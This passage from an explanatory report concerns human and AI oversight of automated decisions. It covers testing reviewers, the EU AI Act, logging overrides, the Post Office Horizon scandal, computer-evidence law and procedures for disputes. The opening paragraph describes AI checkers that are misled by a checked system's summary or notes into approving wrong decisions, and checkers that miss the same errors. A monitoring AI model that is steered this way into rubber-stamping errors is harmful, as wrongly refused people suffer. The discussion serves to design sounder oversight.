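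The study covered short pieces of C and C++ code with invented notes, so its numbers won't transfer to benefit claims, but the design lesson probably will. If a fraud system's summary includes "no back pay in the file", an AI checker may accept this and approve the refusal. The checker should therefore have to search the payslips before it is given the summary or the verdict.

A checker also has to fail on different cases from the system it checks. Two checkers that each catch 70 percent of errors independently catch 91 percent together, but if they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. A model from another company may reduce this overlap, but that isn't guaranteed, so the agency should measure d and f for an AI checker with the same planted files it uses for people.

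### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for essential public benefits. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

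These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires more than a reviewer's sign-off. People must be able to reverse the output, which would rule out a tool like Australia's for aged care, whose result assessors cannot change. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could meet much of it with training and a stop button, although the Pakistani doctors who had taken a course on AI still followed wrong advice. The delay gives organisations time to test their reviewers before the law applies.

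### What to log

An agency should record every override, with the reviewer, the reason and the type of case. The override rate alone is weak evidence of a reviewer's skill, since the best and worst bail judges had similar rates. It is more useful for spotting extremes, such as an examiner who hasn't overridden anything in six months, or a type of claim where everybody rejects the output.

The accuracy of the overrides matters more. A second team should decide a random sample of the overridden cases again without knowing what the code or the reviewer chose. Suppose reviewers make 300 overrides a month, and the second team finds that 40 of a sample of 100 were right. At that rate, the reviewers correct 120 errors a month and introduce 180, so the agency would have 60 fewer errors without them. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 31 to 50 percent, but the evidence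 is strong enough to suspend automatic reversals and send doubtful cases for a second opinion. The team should also sample accepted decisions, because the errors that reviewers missed won't appear in a log of overrides.

The software can easily record how long a reviewer spends on each case and which documents they open. A reviewer who decides in two seconds hasn't read the file, but one who takes ten minutes may not have read it either. If managers set a minimum time, reviewers may just leave the file open. The agency should use these records mainly to check whether it has given reviewers enough time.

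The agency should track the share of planted errors caught by the whole team, because individual figures are too uncertain. If one examiner catches 12 of 20, her true rate could be from about 39 to 78 percent. If a team catches 60 of 100, the range is about 50 to 69 percent. When the code is wrong 4 percent of the time and reviewers overturn 2 percent of correct decisions, they have to catch 48 percent of the code's errors just to offset the ones they introduce. A team that slips from 70 percent to 40 has therefore gone from reducing total errors to increasing them, and a manager might not notice the change from the team's overrides or hours.

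## Let people dispute what the computer says

Even a good team of reviewers misses some errors, and the person a decision affects often knows it is wrong before anyone else does. That helps only if somebody has to listen to her. Almost as soon as the Post Office's Horizon accounting system reached their branches in 1999, British postmasters began complaining that it sometimes reported losses that had never happened. The Post Office treated Horizon's figures as proof that the money was gone.

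### How Horizon created a false shortfall

Horizon recorded each sale, payment and delivery of cash, and calculated how much money a branch should hold. About once a month, staff counted the cash and entered the total. If the total was less than Horizon's figure, the branch had a shortfall. Horizon could therefore show a false shortfall if it recorded more money coming in than had arrived.

In its Horizon Issues judgment of December 2019, the High Court examined 29 alleged bugs in Horizon. About 555 claimants had brought the case, Bates v Post Office. One of the bugs was the Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish village. In October 2015 a postmistress there was moving £8,000 to an outreach branch, a part-time counter serving another community. She scanned the barcode on the pouch of cash, and Horizon recorded the delivery. She pressed Enter to finish, but the screen stayed open, so she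 pressed it again. Horizon recorded the same pouch four times. It now showed £32,000 delivered when only £8,000 had arrived, which left the branch's accounts £24,000 short.

Fujitsu, which built Horizon, later found 112 duplicate deliveries of this kind at 88 branches over about five years. Staff had corrected 108 of them at the time, which supports the Post Office's argument that its checks caught most errors. But the checks could catch these duplicates because the sending branch's record contradicted the receiving branch's. A false entry with no second record would have been much harder to catch.

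Postmasters could look through their own transactions but not Fujitsu's technical logs or its list of known errors. Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's data remotely without the postmaster knowing. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall. At the end of the month a postmaster had to pay the amount or accept it as a debt, and anyone who disagreed had to phone a helpline.

Lee Castleton, a postmaster in Yorkshire, phoned the Post Office's helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000, and in 2007 a judge ruled that because he had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove they were wrong. He couldn't afford a lawyer and lost. Having to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him.

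### The convictions and the inquiry

In England and Wales, the Post Office could bring criminal cases itself, so the organisation claiming the loss also investigated and prosecuted. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that about 1,000 people were prosecuted, including in cases brought by other authorities. Only 50 to 60 were not convicted, and about 236 went to prison.

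Jo Hamilton ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire. The Post Office charged her with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop the theft charge. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Guilty pleas like hers made Horizon look more reliable, just as payments from people who owed nothing made Robodebt's debts look valid.

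Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), found in Volume 1 of its report that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. He also found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known this. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction" that the data was always accurate. Williams now doubts his earlier assumption that the current version is far more robust than the old ones.

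*Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports that about 10,000 people were then eligible for compensation. Some had repaid tens of pounds, while others had lost their homes, health or liberty. The inquiry found a "real possibility" that the scandal led 13 people to kill themselves. Another 59 had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it.

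Volume 1 covers the human impact and compensation, and leaves most of the evidence about who knew what to later volumes. Volume 2 had not appeared by late November 2026. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he would publish the remaining five volumes together and was still some months from finishing. *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, a UA.News article relaying a BBC report, says publication is expected in early 2027. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that police had interviewed 12 of their 15 suspects under caution.

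### The presumption that computers work

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who used a computer's output as evidence to prove that the computer was operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts now presume the computer was working. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it wasn't.

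There were practical reasons for the change. As the Law Gazette explains, a prosecution could fail just because the evidence didn't meet the rule's technical requirements. In one drink-driving case, a court rejected a breath test because the machine's clock was wrong, although the clock didn't affect the alcohol reading. The House of Lords reversed that decision in 1997. A shop that relied on a bank's records might also be unable to prove that the bank's computers worked. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and the Post Office supported the change.

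The Commission also thought section 69 missed the main sources of error. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the barrister Paul Marshall says the Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors were either visible to the operator or caused by what the operator typed. The Dalmellington postmistress did press the key, but nothing on the screen showed her that each press would record another delivery.

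Computer scientists make the more basic objection that a program can handle thousands of cases correctly and fail on the next, so "working properly" is a poor description of a large system. One of them, Harold Thimbleby, adds that people assume computers must be reliable because they are so impressive. The presumption fits statistical models even less well, since they can be wrong about individuals while operating as intended.

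In theory a defendant can rebut the presumption, but the other side usually holds the evidence she needs. The 2019 judgment quotes notes of a 2010 meeting about another Horizon bug, which include a warning that branches might use the bug in court cases if they found out about it. The government argues in the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence caused the wrongful convictions, and that changing the presumption can't stop people from misleading a court. It accepts that a change could help defendants question the evidence.

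The government is right that restoring section 69 would not be enough, because courts had accepted weak proof under it. In a shoplifting case in 1993, the House of Lords allowed a store detective to testify that the tills had been working. A Post Office manager could easily have said the same about Horizon. A proposal that Marshall, Thimbleby and others sent to the ministry in 2020 is more useful, because it would have the prosecution disclose records of such things as known errors, software changes and audits. Defendants could then check whether there was reason to doubt the computer before having to argue that point.

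Reform has been slow. In 2022 ministers had no plans to review the presumption. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence and suggested that reform should cover output generated by software, such as accounts and automated fraud alerts, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readouts. Excluding breathalyser readouts would avoid delaying thousands of driving cases, although breathalysers also use software to calculate their results.

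In February 2026 a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion" (Global Relay, *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*). The next month the House of Lords debated an amendment to a criminal justice bill, and one peer complained that the government's approach still left the "absurdity" of the presumption in place (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In late 2026 the presumption remained, and the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

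### How strongly a shortfall points to theft

Suppose the branches in a large network submit 500,000 monthly accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in 1 of every 10,000. It gets 99.99 percent of accounts right but still produces 50 false shortfalls a year. If theft produces another 50, then

chance of theft given a shortfall = 50 / (50 + 50) = 50 percent.

In this network, the chance that an unexplained shortfall is due to theft is no better than even. A prosecutor who says there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the defendant is innocent is misusing that figure, which is the chance that an honest branch will show a false shortfall. The court needs to know the chance that a branch with a shortfall is honest.

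The table shows what happens if the number of thefts stays at 50 and the software's error rate changes.

| False shortfalls | Number a year | Chance that a shortfall is theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 accounts | 500 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 99% |

Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million accounts without a false shortfall, by the rule of thumb for failure-free tests. This network takes six years to produce that many accounts. Ordinary mistakes, such as giving a customer too much change, weaken the evidence further. If they cause another 100 unexplained shortfalls a year, then at the original error rate only a quarter of the shortfalls are thefts.

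A second shortfall at the same branch may be weaker evidence than it seems. Two false shortfalls would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but a faulty connection or an unusual way of using the screen can cause the same error every month.

Evidence from outside the system is much more useful. Suppose investigators find unexplained deposits in the bank accounts of 60 percent of thieves and 3 percent of honest postmasters. In the original example, 30 of the 50 thieves and 1.5 of the 50 honest people would have such deposits on average. Someone with both a shortfall and unexplained deposits is about 95 percent likely to be a thief. An investigator who looks and finds nothing should become less suspicious, as the Post Office should have done with Jo Hamilton.

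### Rights against automated decisions

European data protection law gives people some rights before a dispute reaches court. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

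Article 22 left a gap by covering only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a score for her. SCHUFA could argue that it only supplied a number and the lender decided. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In practice, she can demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knows how the score works, but the ruling doesn't entitle her to the loan.

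The court ruled on explanations in February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment said she couldn't afford it. The court held that she was entitled to know, in terms she could understand, which of her data the assessment had used and how. A formula would not be enough. It could help to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years. She might then notice if the address on file was wrong. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show it to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

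Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now let software make most significant decisions alone, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. A British loan applicant can therefore still challenge a refusal, but she has lost much of her protection against decisions made by software alone. The Act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so an organisation shouldn't be able to avoid these duties by having someone sign a file without reading it.

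These rights would have done little for most postmasters, because people, not software, decided to sue and prosecute them. Explaining a score doesn't reveal bugs in the software behind it, and a human reviewer may look at the same wrong record. An organisation that wants to find its mistakes needs a dispute procedure that goes further than the law requires.

### A procedure for disputes

The organisation should first keep the evidence behind each decision: the data as they stood that day, the version of the software, the threshold and any changes staff made afterwards. For a language model, it should also keep the instructions, the documents the model read and its full output, since running the model again may give a different answer. It has to keep these records for at least as long as people can challenge the decision.

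The first letter should give the reason for the decision, the data behind it and any known faults that could produce the same result. Staff should include even the faults they think didn't apply, and explain why they think so. The person receiving the letter may know something staff don't, such as that the screen froze that afternoon.

An organization should delay a penalty until the dispute over it is resolved. Suppose an agency demands $5,000 and takes 60 days to resolve a challenge. At 5 percent annual interest, the delay costs the agency about $41, while taking the money immediately might make a family lose its home. Waiting is riskier if someone may still be stealing. The Post Office could have handled that risk by sending a branch less cash and counting it every day with the postmaster, without first demanding that she pay.

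The burden of proof should fall on whoever holds the evidence. The person disputing the decision should say what she thinks is wrong and hand over any relevant papers she has. The organisation must then use its own records to show that the decision was right. Under Robodebt, people instead had to find old payslips, and MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud. If the organisation can't produce the records by a fixed deadline, it should drop the demand. Someone who had no part in the original decision should decide the dispute, and should be able to reverse that decision and order a search of the technical logs. If she still disagrees, she should be able to appeal to an independent tribunal.

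Finally, one team should look at all the complaints together. Many postmasters told the inquiry that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having their problem. The Dalmellington bug lasted about five years. Staff corrected its effects more than 100 times, but each correction only settled one branch's accounts and didn't lead anyone to the cause.

A simple count can reveal such a pattern. Suppose an average of two branches a month report an unexplained shortfall after a cash delivery. If nothing has changed, nine or more will report one in only about one month out of 4,200. A team that tracks 50 kinds of complaint would get a false alarm this strong about once every seven years, so it has time to investigate each one.

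When the team finds a fault, it should search the records for everyone affected and reopen their cases, including those of people who paid without complaining. By October 2025 the Post Office and the government had paid over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, according to the Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. Some had to choose without a lawyer between a fixed payment and an individual assessment, and Williams recommended that the government pay for legal advice on the choice. An organisation that corrects its own mistakes should offer the same help, because people who once accepted a false debt may also accept too little compensation.
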